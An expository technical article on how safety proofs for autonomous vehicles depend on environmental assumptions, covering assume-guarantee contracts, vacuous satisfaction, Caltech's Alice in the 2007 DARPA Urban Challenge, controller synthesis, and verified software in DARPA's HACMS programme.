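# Environmental Assumptions in Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems

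## How a proof of safety depends on its surroundings

An environmental assumption is a condition that a system's surroundings must meet for the proof of its safety to apply. The idea belongs to formal verification, a field of computer science and engineering that uses mathematical proof, usually with the help of software, to show that a system behaves as it should. Engineers have used formal verification on driverless cars, military vehicles, aircraft systems and spacecraft. Their proofs are about a mathematical model, which consists of equations for the vehicle's motion, rules for its controller, and assumptions about its environment, such as the grip of the road and the behavior of other drivers. If the real surroundings don't match these assumptions, the proof no longer supports any conclusion about the real vehicle.

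A test shows how a system behaved in the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every case in the model, including infinitely many that nobody will ever try. To get that coverage, engineers need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and under what conditions. "The car drives safely" is too vague. "If the car travels at no more than 10 m/s and a stationary obstacle lies at least 15 m ahead, the car stops before reaching it" is much closer to what they need. Designers also set an operating domain, the range of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic) for which they design a system and claim its guarantees. For a shuttle bus, this might be one campus, in daylight, below 25 km/h. The limits of the operating domain usually become assumptions in the proof, but a proof tends to need many more, some so ordinary that nobody thinks to write them down.

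### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose that a vehicle detects a stationary obstacle 15 m ahead and must stop before reaching it. During the reaction time t, while the software processes the detection and the brakes take hold, the vehicle carries on at its speed v and covers a distance v·t. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a and covers a further v²/2a. The stopping distance is the sum:

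d = v·t + v²/2a

At a speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h) and a reaction time of 0.5 s, the vehicle travels 5 m before the brakes act. If the brakes achieve 8 m/s², it needs another 6.25 m, so it stops after 11.25 m, 3.75 m short of the obstacle. If they achieve only 4 m/s², it would need another 12.5 m, or 17.5 m in all, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

The two calculations differ only in the road. The vehicle is the same, and its software issues the same command at the same moment. On level ground, the maximum braking deceleration is roughly the coefficient of friction between tyre and road multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, so the two illustrative braking figures correspond to coefficients of about 0.8 and 0.4.

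If a vehicle travels at no more than 10 m/s, reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² or more, it stops within 15 m. It covers at most v·t = 5 m before braking and at most v²/2a = 10 m while braking. This proof holds for every combination of values within those limits. It does not apply to a road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², but that does not mean a collision will follow there. At 8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s, the vehicle would stop on that road in 12 m.

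The formula also depends on conditions that checking its algebra would not reveal. It has no term for the obstacle's speed because its author assumed the obstacle was stationary. With braking of 8 m/s², the whole manoeuvre lasts 1.75 s. A person walking briskly towards the vehicle at 2 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time and ends up 25 cm from the bumper, while a person running at 3 m/s is hit. The formula also omits the slope of the road and any delay beyond the half second before the brakes reach full force.

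### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers write a conditional guarantee of this sort as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) in which the component's behaviour satisfies the guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. For the braking controller, A is that the road allows a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², that the controller is alerted to the obstacle at a distance of 15 m or more, and that the obstacle does not move. G is that the vehicle stops before the obstacle. The speed limit and the reaction time do not belong in A if the controller enforces them, because they are then properties of the component that its designers can establish by examining it.

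*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact definition of a contract for systems that evolve in time steps. The assumption is a set of input signals, and the guarantee is a set of pairs of input and output signals. A system satisfies the contract if every input in the assumption, paired with any output the system could produce from it, lies in the guarantee. In one example, the input is a constant between −1 and 1, and the output must be within 2⁻ᵏ of it at step k. Two quite different systems satisfy this contract. One copies its input directly to its output, and the other starts with an output of zero and closes half of the remaining gap at each step.

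If both systems receive a constant input of 2, which breaks the assumption, the copying system still makes no error, but the gap-closing system's error is twice what the contract allows at every step. Both systems satisfy the contract, and both proofs remain correct. Someone choosing between them from the contract alone could not have known that only one would tolerate a broken assumption.

Refinement orders contracts by how strict they are. Sharf and colleagues define one contract as refining another if it assumes less and, wherever the other's assumption holds, guarantees at least as much. Suppose that the designers of the vehicle cut its top speed from 10 to 8 m/s. They can now prove that it stops at least 3 m short of the obstacle on any road that allows 4 m/s². This contract refines the original one, which needed 5 m/s² and left no margin. Any component that satisfies the refined contract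 also satisfies the original, because surroundings that meet the original assumption also meet the weaker one, and the stronger guarantee includes the original. An engineer may therefore swap in the slower controller without redoing the proofs that relied on the faster one, provided that none of them needed the higher speed. Weakening an assumption usually reduces performance, which in this example is the vehicle's top speed.

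A guarantee cannot replace an assumption. Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink (2021) point out in *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* that a component cannot restrict its own inputs. A braking controller, for example, cannot guarantee a dry road. Any restriction on inputs in the guarantee must therefore already be in the assumption, or no component can satisfy the contract.

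Assumptions about other components are different, because those components may be able to guarantee them. Suppose the vehicle's camera has its own contract, which guarantees that in daylight and clear air it reports every obstacle in the lane at a distance of 15 m or more. The braking controller assumes such a report. When the two are connected in series, the camera's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption, meaning that the assumption is proved and no longer taken on trust. The combined contract guarantees that the vehicle stops in time in daylight and clear air, on a road that allows braking at 5 m/s², with a stationary obstacle. It no longer includes the 15 m condition. Sharf and colleagues prove the general rule for such a cascade: the combined assumption admits exactly those inputs for which every output that the upstream guarantee allows also meets the downstream assumption.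 If the camera can guarantee only 12 m, the two contracts no longer fit, and the designers must compensate for the shorter distance elsewhere, for instance by requiring a road that allows about 7.1 m/s².

Because no component controls the road's grip, the daylight or whether the obstacle is stationary, no component's guarantee can discharge the assumptions about them. These assumptions therefore remain after composition. However many parts engineers verify and join, the assumption of the whole system still includes conditions that no part controls.

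### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists developed this style of reasoning for programs that run side by side. A timeline in slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, starts with Jayadev Misra in 1981, when he and Mani Chandy published a method for proving properties of networks of processes that exchange messages. Cliff Jones proposed a related scheme in 1983 for programs that share memory. Each program has a rely condition, which limits the changes other programs may make, and a guarantee condition, which limits the changes the program itself may make.

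These methods had to handle circular assumptions, which do not arise when a camera feeds a brake. Suppose two cars drive side by side, and each keeps to its lane as long as the other does. It does not follow that either car stays in its lane, since both could leave at once without contradicting these assumptions. Misra and Chandy, and later Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport in the 1990s, solved this problem by requiring each car to keep to its lane for at least one step longer than the other has. If both start in their lanes, both are still there after one step, then after two, and so on. This reasoning is sound for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. It fails in general for properties which state that something eventually happens. For example, if two programs will each reply once the other has replied, both may wait forever.

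Later authors turned the method into a general theory of design. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste and colleagues, 2018) sets out a mathematical "meta-theory" meant to cover the various kinds of contract that others had proposed. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) gives a commercial reason for using contracts, which is that technical contracts between a manufacturer and its suppliers can complement the legal ones and let each supplier develop its part independently. This is efficient, but the people who prove a guarantee may never meet the people who know whether its assumption is true.

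### Vacuous satisfaction

In logic, a contract (A, G) amounts to the statement "A implies G". For contracts in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time, Oca, Hermo and Bolotov state in *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* that a system that fulfils the contract exists if and only if a system that fulfils the formula "A implies G" exists. That formula is true whenever A is false, whether or not G holds. Suppose A is the condition that the road allows braking of at least 5 m/s², and G is that the vehicle stops before the obstacle. If the road allows only weaker braking, the formula is true even if the vehicle hits the obstacle.

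| A: enough grip | G: vehicle stops in time | A implies G | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Dry surface, normal stop |
| true | false | false | Dry surface, collision: the controller is at fault |
| false | true | true | Slippery surface, but the vehicle was going slowly |
| false | false | true | Slippery surface, collision |

Only the second row violates the contract. In the last row the vehicle hits the obstacle, but the contract is still satisfied because its assumption about the road is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The verification is correct, because the contract does not require the controller to stop on a slippery road. An investigator who checked only whether the controller met its contract would find that it did.

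Vacuous satisfaction can also arise during design, before anyone builds a system. One requirement in the definition of refinement that Shali and colleagues use is that every system that implements the stricter contract also implements the looser one. This holds vacuously if no system can implement the stricter contract, so an impossible contract refines any contract whose assumption is at least as narrow as its own. Shali and colleagues give an example in which the output must equal the rate of change of an arbitrary input, which no system in the class they study can achieve. A design team that checked only refinement could prove it correctly and still give a supplier a contract that cannot be implemented.

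A component's own actions can affect whether its assumption holds. Suppose a driving controller's contract assumes that the vehicle is on a mapped road. If the controller steers off the map at the first difficulty, it makes the assumption false, and from then on it satisfies the contract whatever it does. The usual defence is to assume only conditions that the component cannot influence, but this is hard for a moving vehicle, because where it goes determines much of what surrounds it.

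### From the model to the real vehicle

Everything up to this point is mathematics. That the vehicle stops within 15 m follows from the numbers, whereas only measurement can settle whether a particular road on a particular morning allows 5 m/s². Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, draw this line formally in a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls a physical process. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, a property of a model, from an operational guarantee, the corresponding property of the real system in its real environment. Their formula connects the two:

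(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The model is m, and x is what the engineers prepared in advance, such as test records or training data. The real system is w, the environment it runs in is e, and u is all four together. Ĝ is the abstract guarantee and G is the operational one. In words, if the model has the property and the assumption holds for the whole combination, then the real system has the property too.

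In the stopping example, m is the formula for d with its lower limit of 5 m/s² on braking, and x might be the record of the brake tests from which engineers took that limit. The vehicle with its present tyres is w, and the road under it is e. The assumption, which relates all four, is that this vehicle on this road brakes at 5 m/s² or more. Worn tyres or rain can make it false. Less obviously, it can also be false if the engineers ran every test in summer, because the limit they took from those tests may be too high for other seasons. The proof about m remains valid in all of these cases.

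If A is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be possible to satisfy and possible to refute, and their survey leaves out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. They cite a more specific assumption from a safety proof that allows for missing sensor readings. It limits how many readings can be missing in any run of a fixed number of successive readings, and somebody with a log file can check whether that limit was met.

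They also observe that assume-guarantee frameworks usually treat assumptions as statements to prove, whereas an assumption at the edge of the system links it to a world that is not formal. The vehicle has both kinds of assumption. The controller's assumption that it will receive a report at 15 m became provable once the camera had a contract. The assumption about the road's grip can't be proved this way, so someone has to measure the grip, monitor it during operation, or accept the risk.

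Software engineers had reached a similar view thirty years earlier by a different route. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, were trying to define what a requirement for a computer system is. In an account of their joint work on her website, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". Customers want something to be true in the world, and the machine is a means of bringing it about. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) therefore separates three descriptions. The requirement R describes what should be true in the world. The environment properties E describe what is true of the world regardless of the machine. The specification S describes only how the machine must behave where it meets the world, which is a narrower use of the word than is usual in verification. The developer must find an S that, together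 with E, implies R.

Jackson and Zave use the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The software can neither detect an entry nor make anyone pay. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave connect these signals and controls to the requirement using facts about the turnstile: each entry follows a push, pushes and entries alternate, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The software can therefore meet the requirement by locking the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, provided it does so before the next visitor pushes. They also use the fact that hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before another push. The software therefore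 has up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier, and it is better to wait for some of that time in case another coin arrives.

If the damping wears out and the interval shrinks to 500 milliseconds, software that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets S, and visitors get in without paying. The proof that R follows from S and E is still valid, but E has become false, just as the assumption about the road's grip did.

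A well-made specification can make such a failure harder to notice. Jackson (1997) writes in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification lets the implementer build the machine "without further environment knowledge". This is its purpose, and it lets large projects divide their work. It also means that a programmer can use the figure of 760 milliseconds without knowing that it depends on a hydraulic damper.

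In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde extends the scheme by sorting the statements in E according to how far people can rely on them. Some are laws of nature. Others are hypotheses that normally hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C, or expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. He also requires that all the statements be consistent with one another. Consistency matters because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. If one engineer assumes a braking rate of at least 5 m/s² on all roads, and a colleague assumes an icy road that allows only 1 m/s², their combined assumptions can be used to prove that the vehicle stops within any distance, however short.

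### How an assumption stays hidden

An assumption can fail while everyone involved believes the system has been verified. The right response depends a good deal on whether the assumption was never written down, was written down but placed outside the scope of the work, or was written down and wrong.

A proof can depend on an assumption that no document states, such as the stationary obstacle in the stopping formula. Van Lamsweerde takes a more serious example from Jackson, the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on a rainy day. He writes that the braking logic might have rested on an implicit belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. This belief fails when a tyre aquaplanes, sliding on standing water without turning. His "might have" is appropriate because the claim that designers relied on an implicit assumption is partly a reconstruction. Li and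 colleagues find that papers on cyber-physical systems often leave conditions on sensing and perception implicit, even where safety plainly depends on accurate measurement.

Engineers may also state a condition and exclude its failure from their guarantee. The manual for the vehicle might read "dry roads only". Security engineers do the same with a threat model, which lists the attacks a system should withstand and excludes the rest. Van Lamsweerde asks whether the designers of an automatic handbrake should consider a thief who releases it. Either answer is defensible, and some boundary is unavoidable, since nobody can verify a system against everything. In an example from Jackson and Zave, a zoo wants every paying visitor to get in. No machine could guarantee this, because a queue or a police cordon might keep a visitor out, so they require only that the machine not prevent entry itself.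 An excluded condition causes trouble when people who have not read the exclusion hear that the system is verified, or when rain starts while the vehicle is out on a dry road.

Finally, a stated assumption may be false under conditions the designers meant to cover. Van Lamsweerde describes a handbrake that releases itself when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day it can release the brake when the driver does not want to move. To find such cases, he recommends negating each questionable assumption and searching for circumstances that would make the negation true. Once the search has identified the air conditioner, the designers can make the brake ignore the increases in engine speed that the air conditioner causes, or give the driver a button to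 release the brake instead. The method cannot be applied to unwritten assumptions, and its results depend on how much the searchers know about cars.

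## A driverless car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge: assumptions between software components

In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles to find their way through town-like streets among moving traffic. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered Alice, a modified Ford E350 van with laser scanners, radars, cameras and 25 processors, which ran about 25 programs at once. In the qualifying event Alice repeatedly got stuck in an intersection because some of these programs worked badly together. One piece of Alice's software relied on an assumption about another piece, rather than about the road or the weather, and the team had not worked out what that assumption was.

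### Stuck in the intersection

*Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, describes how Alice did in the qualifying event, which had three test areas and allowed each vehicle two attempts at each. Alice completed the course in Area B, which tested parking and basic navigation without traffic, with only minor errors. In Area C it behaved correctly at intersections and turned round at a surprise roadblock, but ran out of time. In Area A, 10 to 12 human-driven cars circled a figure-eight road, and Alice had to stop at a T-intersection, turn left into the traffic, and keep circling for 30 minutes. In both attempts it got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, stuttering in the middle of the intersection, and nearly caused a collision.

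Four parts of the software were involved. A path planner produced a series of waypoints from the road map, the obstacles and the mission goals. A path follower calculated the steering and acceleration that would keep Alice on that path. An obstacle avoidance component could override the path follower and brake hard if Alice came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. The program that sent commands to the steering motor limited how fast the wheels could be steered at low speed, to protect the hardware.

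When Alice pulled away from a stop and the planner gave it a path with a sharp left turn, the steering limit made it stray from the path, so the obstacle avoidance component braked. Alice still could not steer sharply at the lower speed, and when it accelerated again the same thing happened.

The team had run thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of field tests without finding this fault, which occurred only with a particular combination of path, speed and braking. Wongpiromsarn writes that the team partly understood it shortly before the second attempt in Area A, but had too little time to change such a complex system and check the result.

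### A model of the van and its controller

After the event, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, analysed the fault mathematically. In their model the van has a position, a heading and a speed v. If the distance between its axles is L and the steering angle is φ, the heading changes at the rate (v/L)·tan φ. Every Δ seconds the controller updates two errors. The deviation e₁ is the sideways distance between the van and the current straight segment of its path, and the disorientation e₂ is the angle between the van's heading and that segment. The controller then calculates the steering angle it needs to return to the path:

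φ_d = −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂

Here k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The angle it sends to the wheels has the same direction as φ_d, but its size is the smaller of |φ_d| and δv, where δ is another constant. This cap models the steering protection. It limits the angle but not the rate of turning, which Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe as a simplifying but conservative assumption.

The cap made tight bends harder for Alice at lower speeds, the opposite of what a human driver would expect. With L = 3.5 m and δ = 0.1, which are among the plotted values, a van moving at 5 m/s can steer by up to 0.5 radians and turn in a circle of radius 6.4 m. At 2 m/s it can steer by only 0.2 radians, and the radius grows to about 17 m.

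To prove that the van stays near its path, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues look for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. A limit on the deviation alone won't do, because a van at the limit and pointing away from the path would cross it a moment later. Their invariant therefore has four limits:

- The deviation |e₁| is at most ε₀.
- The steering demand |k₁e₁ + k₂e₂| is at most φ₀.
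- The speed is at most v_max.
- The speed is at least φ_b/δ, where φ_b is a constant no smaller than φ₀.

The minimum speed keeps the cap δv from falling below the steering demand, so the wheels always turn as far as the controller commands.

Since the controller acts only every Δ seconds, the proof must also show that the van cannot leave the set between two actions. For each limit, the proof divides the states into two groups. In the first group, the van is too far inside the set to reach the limit before the controller acts again. In the second, the controller's command ensures that if the van did reach the limit, its motion there would carry it back inwards or along the edge. This shows that the van stays in the set at every moment, without solving the equations of motion.

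### Which paths the controller can follow

The invariant holds easily while the van follows one straight segment, and in fact the errors shrink as it goes. The difficulty comes at the corners. When the van passes a waypoint and the next segment points in a direction that differs by an angle σ, its disorientation changes by σ at once, although the van itself has not turned. This can add k₂|σ| to the steering demand. If φₙ is the limit to which the steering demand has shrunk by the end of the old segment, the van can take the corner only if

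φₙ + k₂|σ| ≤ φ₀

The full condition has two more terms that make it stricter, and a similar inequality covers the deviation. Because φₙ falls as the segment gets longer, a long segment can end in a sharper corner than a short one. The paper plots the largest permitted angle for segments of up to 20 m, on a scale that stops at 14 degrees. If no corner exceeded 14 degrees, a right-angled turn would need at least seven corners.

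Each segment must also be at least 2v_maxΔ + ε₀ long. Every new path must begin at the van's current position, and when the path arrives, the van must not be going too fast or pointing too far from the direction of the path's first segment. The brakes may come on only when the speed is somewhat above φ_b/δ, and they must come off before the speed drops too far.

If all this holds, the van stays within ε₀ of its path and reaches one waypoint after another. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also assume that all planned paths stay at least the maximum deviation away from obstacles, which lets them conclude that the van never hits anything.

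These conditions are the assumption of a contract, and the guarantee is that the van stays close to its path. For the controller, the planner and the component that triggers the brakes are part of the environment, just as the road is. Unlike the road, though, both were written by the same team as the controller. A planner can check the length of its segments and the angles between them before it sends a path, so the team could have ensured that this assumption held if they had known about it.

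They would also have had to choose which assumption to impose, because raising φ₀ allows sharper corners but also raises the minimum speed, which restricts braking. With δ = 0.1, a limit of 0.2 radians requires at least 2 m/s, and a limit of 0.5 radians at least 5 m/s. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that, without having quantified this trade-off, "we inadvertently allowed a path to have sharp turns" and also allowed braking at low speeds. In their simulations, the van made a sharp left turn when the path met the conditions, and a path that violated them reproduced the stuttering.

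They conclude that the design was not inherently flawed and that an unfortunate choice of parameters caused the fault. The proof supports this only for a moving van. A stationary van is outside the invariant because its speed is below φ_b/δ, and the brakes must be released before they can bring the van to a halt. The test in Area A required a complete stop before the turn. The theorem therefore does not cover the first metres after a stop, when the van is slow and can steer least. A complete safety argument for Alice would need a separate proof for stopping and starting.

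### Generating a controller from its specification

Proving Alice's controller safe took a long argument by hand, after the event. The second half of Wongpiromsarn's thesis covers synthesis, in which software generates a controller from a specification, making the controller correct by construction. The specifications are in linear temporal logic, where □p means that p is always true, ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □◇p means that p is true infinitely often.

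The thesis uses a class of formulas known as Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1):

(ψ_init ∧ □ψ_e ∧ ⋀ □◇ψ_f) ⇒ (⋀ □ψ_s ∧ ⋀ □◇ψ_g)

The left side contains the assumptions. ψ_init describes the starting state, ψ_e describes how the environment may change, and each ψ_f is something that must keep happening in the environment, such as an intersection becoming clear. The right side contains the guarantees, which are rules the system must never break (ψ_s) and goals it must keep reaching (ψ_g).

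Synthesis software treats this formula as a game between the system and its environment, which the system wins if the formula is true. A specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that wins against every possible behaviour of the environment. For GR(1), an algorithm by Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar checks this and constructs the strategy in time that grows with the cube of the number of states. Every additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so it can be very large. Wongpiromsarn and others in the Caltech group later made this approach available in TuLiP (Temporal Logic Planning), a Python toolbox.

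### An overtaking rule that no car can obey

Imagine a road with two lanes, divided into five cells. A driverless car starts in the right lane at cell 1, and another car is standing in the right lane at cell 3. In each step the driverless car may stay where it is or move on to the next cell, in either lane. At any step the other car may drive off and not return. The specification has three parts:

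- The driverless car never enters a cell that the other car occupies.
- It uses the left lane only if the right-hand cell beside it is occupied.
- It eventually reaches cell 5.

No controller can meet this specification. Suppose the driverless car is in cell 2 and the other car is still stopped in cell 3. If the driverless car waits, the other car might stay forever, and the driverless car would never reach cell 5. If it drives straight on, it hits the other car. If it pulls into the left lane, the other car might drive off during the same step, leaving the driverless car in the left lane beside an empty cell. A real driver would be unlikely to choose that moment deliberately, but a guarantee has to cover the case.

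The specification becomes realisable with the added assumption that the other car does not leave while the driverless car is within one cell of it. The driverless car can then pull out, pass the other car while it is still there, and return to the right lane at cell 4. If the other car leaves before the driverless car gets that close, the driverless car drives straight on.

Wongpiromsarn adds the same assumption to a similar road model so that the rule about staying in lane is achievable. Other drivers have no reason to behave as assumed. A designer could instead relax the rule and give the car a few seconds to return to its lane, which is closer to how people drive. When a specification is unrealisable, the software helps the designer choose by reporting a starting state from which the environment can make any controller violate the specification.

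In the road model, obstacles could also appear without warning a short distance ahead. The synthesis took about 20 seconds and produced a controller with 2,845 states. In simulation, the car drove as close as possible to the line between the lanes, because it had to be ready to swerve and the specification did not require it to keep to the centre of its lane.

Wongpiromsarn then modelled a network of six roads and three intersections, divided into 282 cells. A single controller for the whole network could have had as many as 10⁸⁷ states, so the method solves a series of short problems, each with fewer than 900 states. One assumption was that obstacles never block a road completely. When a simulation broke this assumption, the planner reached a state that its strategy did not cover. It reported the failure to the route-planning software, which removed the blocked stretch, and the car made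 a U-turn and finished its task by another route.

Another simulation included a disturbance, such as a sideways push, that the model used for synthesis omitted. The disturbance was at most a tenth as strong as the car's control input. After overtaking, the car stayed in the opposite lane and drifted slowly along it, although the planner kept sending commands to return.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

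A GR(1) specification is an implication from assumptions to guarantees, so it holds whenever the assumptions are false, even if the guarantees fail. Synthesis makes this problem worse because the software searches for any strategy that satisfies the specification, including one that makes the assumptions false.

Two of the road-network assumptions together let the car satisfy its specification by parking. They are that an obstacle doesn't disappear while the car is near it, and that the cells the car has to visit, and those next to them, are free of obstacles infinitely often. Suppose a broken-down van occupies one of these cells, and the driverless car stops directly behind it and never moves again. If the van stays, the cell is never free, and if it leaves, an obstacle has disappeared while the car was near it. Either way an assumption fails, so the car satisfies the specification without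 completing its task. In simulation, the car did complete its task.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) examines how synthesis should treat assumptions in general. In Wongpiromsarn's thesis, the general form of specification allows assumptions about the environment to mention only environment variables. This is the usual precaution against controllers that meet their specification by making the assumptions false, but it prevents designers from describing how other drivers respond to the car. The assumption about disappearing obstacles mentions the car's position, so it does not fit this form, and Wongpiromsarn has to justify it separately.

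Synthesis can also require that the controller always leave the environment some way to satisfy the assumptions made about it. This would rule out parking behind the van for ever, but the car could still wait two cells back, since the van would then be free to leave.

Another approach is to judge a controller by the situations in which it reaches its real goal. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) assigns each controller the set of input sequences on which the goal holds. On every sequence in which the van later drives away, a car that moves on when the cell is free succeeds, while a car that parks for good behind the van fails. This set is also the assumption under which the controller works, and designers can compare it with the traffic they expect.

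## Verified military vehicles and the attacks left out of scope

The fault in Alice's software appeared only under a certain combination of path, speed and braking. An attacker can look for such a combination and cause it deliberately, so an assumption that almost never fails by accident may still give no protection. DARPA took up this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from August 2012 to April 2017. According to DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, the agency wanted tools that generate vehicle software along with a machine-checkable proof that the software meets its specification and its safety and security policies.

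### The vehicles and the threat model

HACMS had an air team and a ground team. In each, researchers developed their methods on an experimental vehicle, and engineers then applied them to a military one. The air team used the SMACCMcopter, a commercial quadcopter with new software, and then Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 m long that can fly itself or carry pilots. The ground vehicles were a US Army research robot called the GVR-Bot and a self-driving Heavy Equipment Transporter, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that supplied the operating systems. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the air team, which also included Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and Trustworthy Systems. The air team's project cost 18 million dollars.

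Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe the threat model they used as the programme's managers. The attacker knows everything about the vehicle, including its design and all its source code, but has no physical access to it. The managers concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once over a wide area. To limit the scope of the work, they also assumed that the hardware was correct. Their paper covers only security problems caused by errors in implementing software. It lists many other sources of problems, including the specification, the configuration, and users who misuse a system out of ignorance or malice.

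### Two assumptions about commands

The air team had to decide what "secure" should mean for an aircraft that takes orders by radio. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues start from two assumptions. The first is that an authorised user may issue any command, even one that would crash the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. The second is that nobody can keep attackers off the radio spectrum, so an attacker can always jam the link or flood the receiver with messages.

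Because of the assumption about authorised users, the guarantees do not cover what a command does. The aircraft can check that a command has the right format and comes from somebody with the right credentials, and one of the team's requirements is that it executes only well-formed commands from the ground station. No requirement derived in this way would stop it from obeying an order to fly into a hillside. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

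The assumption about jamming weakens the guarantee that the aircraft obeys its owner. It does not affect the guarantee against forged commands, because jamming can stop a message from arriving but cannot give a forgery valid credentials. The requirement became that the aircraft executes authorised commands in good time, provided that nobody is blocking the link. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team proved a corresponding property for the quadcopter, that every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft will eventually affect the motor controller. The team also specified a fixed "no-communication behaviour" for when nothing gets through. An attacker with a jammer can therefore decide when the aircraft switches to that behaviour but cannot change the behaviour itself.

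### Checking contracts down the architecture

Each aircraft had a flight control computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. The air team described their software in AADL, a language for modelling how the parts of an embedded system connect, and attached assume-guarantee contracts to the parts that mattered for security. They used their own tool, AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment), to check that the contracts were compatible.

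AGREE tries to prove a system's guarantee from the system's assumptions and the contracts of its parts. It can use a part's guarantee only if that part's own assumptions have held up to that point. If a part consists of smaller parts, AGREE checks it the same way. When a proof fails, AGREE produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which all the parts' contracts hold but the system's guarantee does not.

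Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, describes how this worked for Little Bird. The helicopter follows a NATO standard that gives each ground station a level of control from 1 to 5. A station needs level 3 to operate the camera, level 4 to navigate the aircraft, and level 5 to launch and land it as well. An authentication component decrypts incoming messages and passes on the valid ones. A level manager then checks whether the current level permits each message, and an input component turns navigation messages into instructions for the flight computer.

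The level manager's contract assumes that each request for control contains sensible values, such as a requested level between 1 and 5. The authentication component guarantees this. AGREE used the components' contracts to prove that a navigation command reaches the input component only if the current level is at least 4, and that the aircraft accepts a request for control within 200 milliseconds when the current level is 3.

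AGREE cannot prove the contracts of individual threads, the smallest units of running software in the architecture, because threads have no smaller parts to reason from. Engineers must verify these contracts by other means. Cofer and colleagues suggest model checking, which explores all the states a program can reach, or tests that exercise as much of the code as possible. If engineers only test a thread, everything AGREE proves from its contract depends on those tests having found its faults. The contracts also left out an important check. Boeing's level manager searched a list of pre-authorised ground stations before granting control, but Rockwell Collins did not model this search and suggested that whoever builds the component should have to show that the search works.

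The proofs also needed assumptions about how the software runs, and the engineers knew that some of these were untrue:

- They assumed that no thread interrupts another, which they call "actually false". They argue that it does no harm because each thread runs for a tiny fraction of the time between its activations.
- They assumed that a thread produces no output until it has finished. This is wrong for such software in general, but they considered it acceptable here because each modelled component produces only one output per run.
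- They assumed that the software converts messages correctly when it passes them between components.
- They assumed that a new message overwrites an old one, whereas the real software keeps messages in a queue. AGREE has no good way to model queues, and the engineers felt that its results still gave "some assurance of correctness even if this assumption is not true".

The team expected that a station with the right level could always upload a route. Because of the assumption about queues, AGREE found a counterexample in which a later message erased the route before the input component read it. The engineers attributed this to the model. Another counterexample suggested that the specification was wrong. It said that the helicopter could enter a certain flight mode only while the level was 4 or 5. AGREE found that a station could order the change of mode and give up control before the change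 was complete, so that the helicopter entered the mode at level 0. The engineers concluded that the specification should probably have referred to the level when the order arrived.

### From the model to the aircraft

Four more technologies connected the verified model to the machine. A tool called Trusted Build generated the system's connecting code from the AADL model, so engineers did not have to copy the design by hand. Galois designed Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. The mission computers ran seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose developers had proved that its compiled code meets its specification. They had also proved that it enforces isolation, so no data can pass between components that are unconnected in the model. The quadcopter's flight computer ran eChronos, a verified operating system for small processors.

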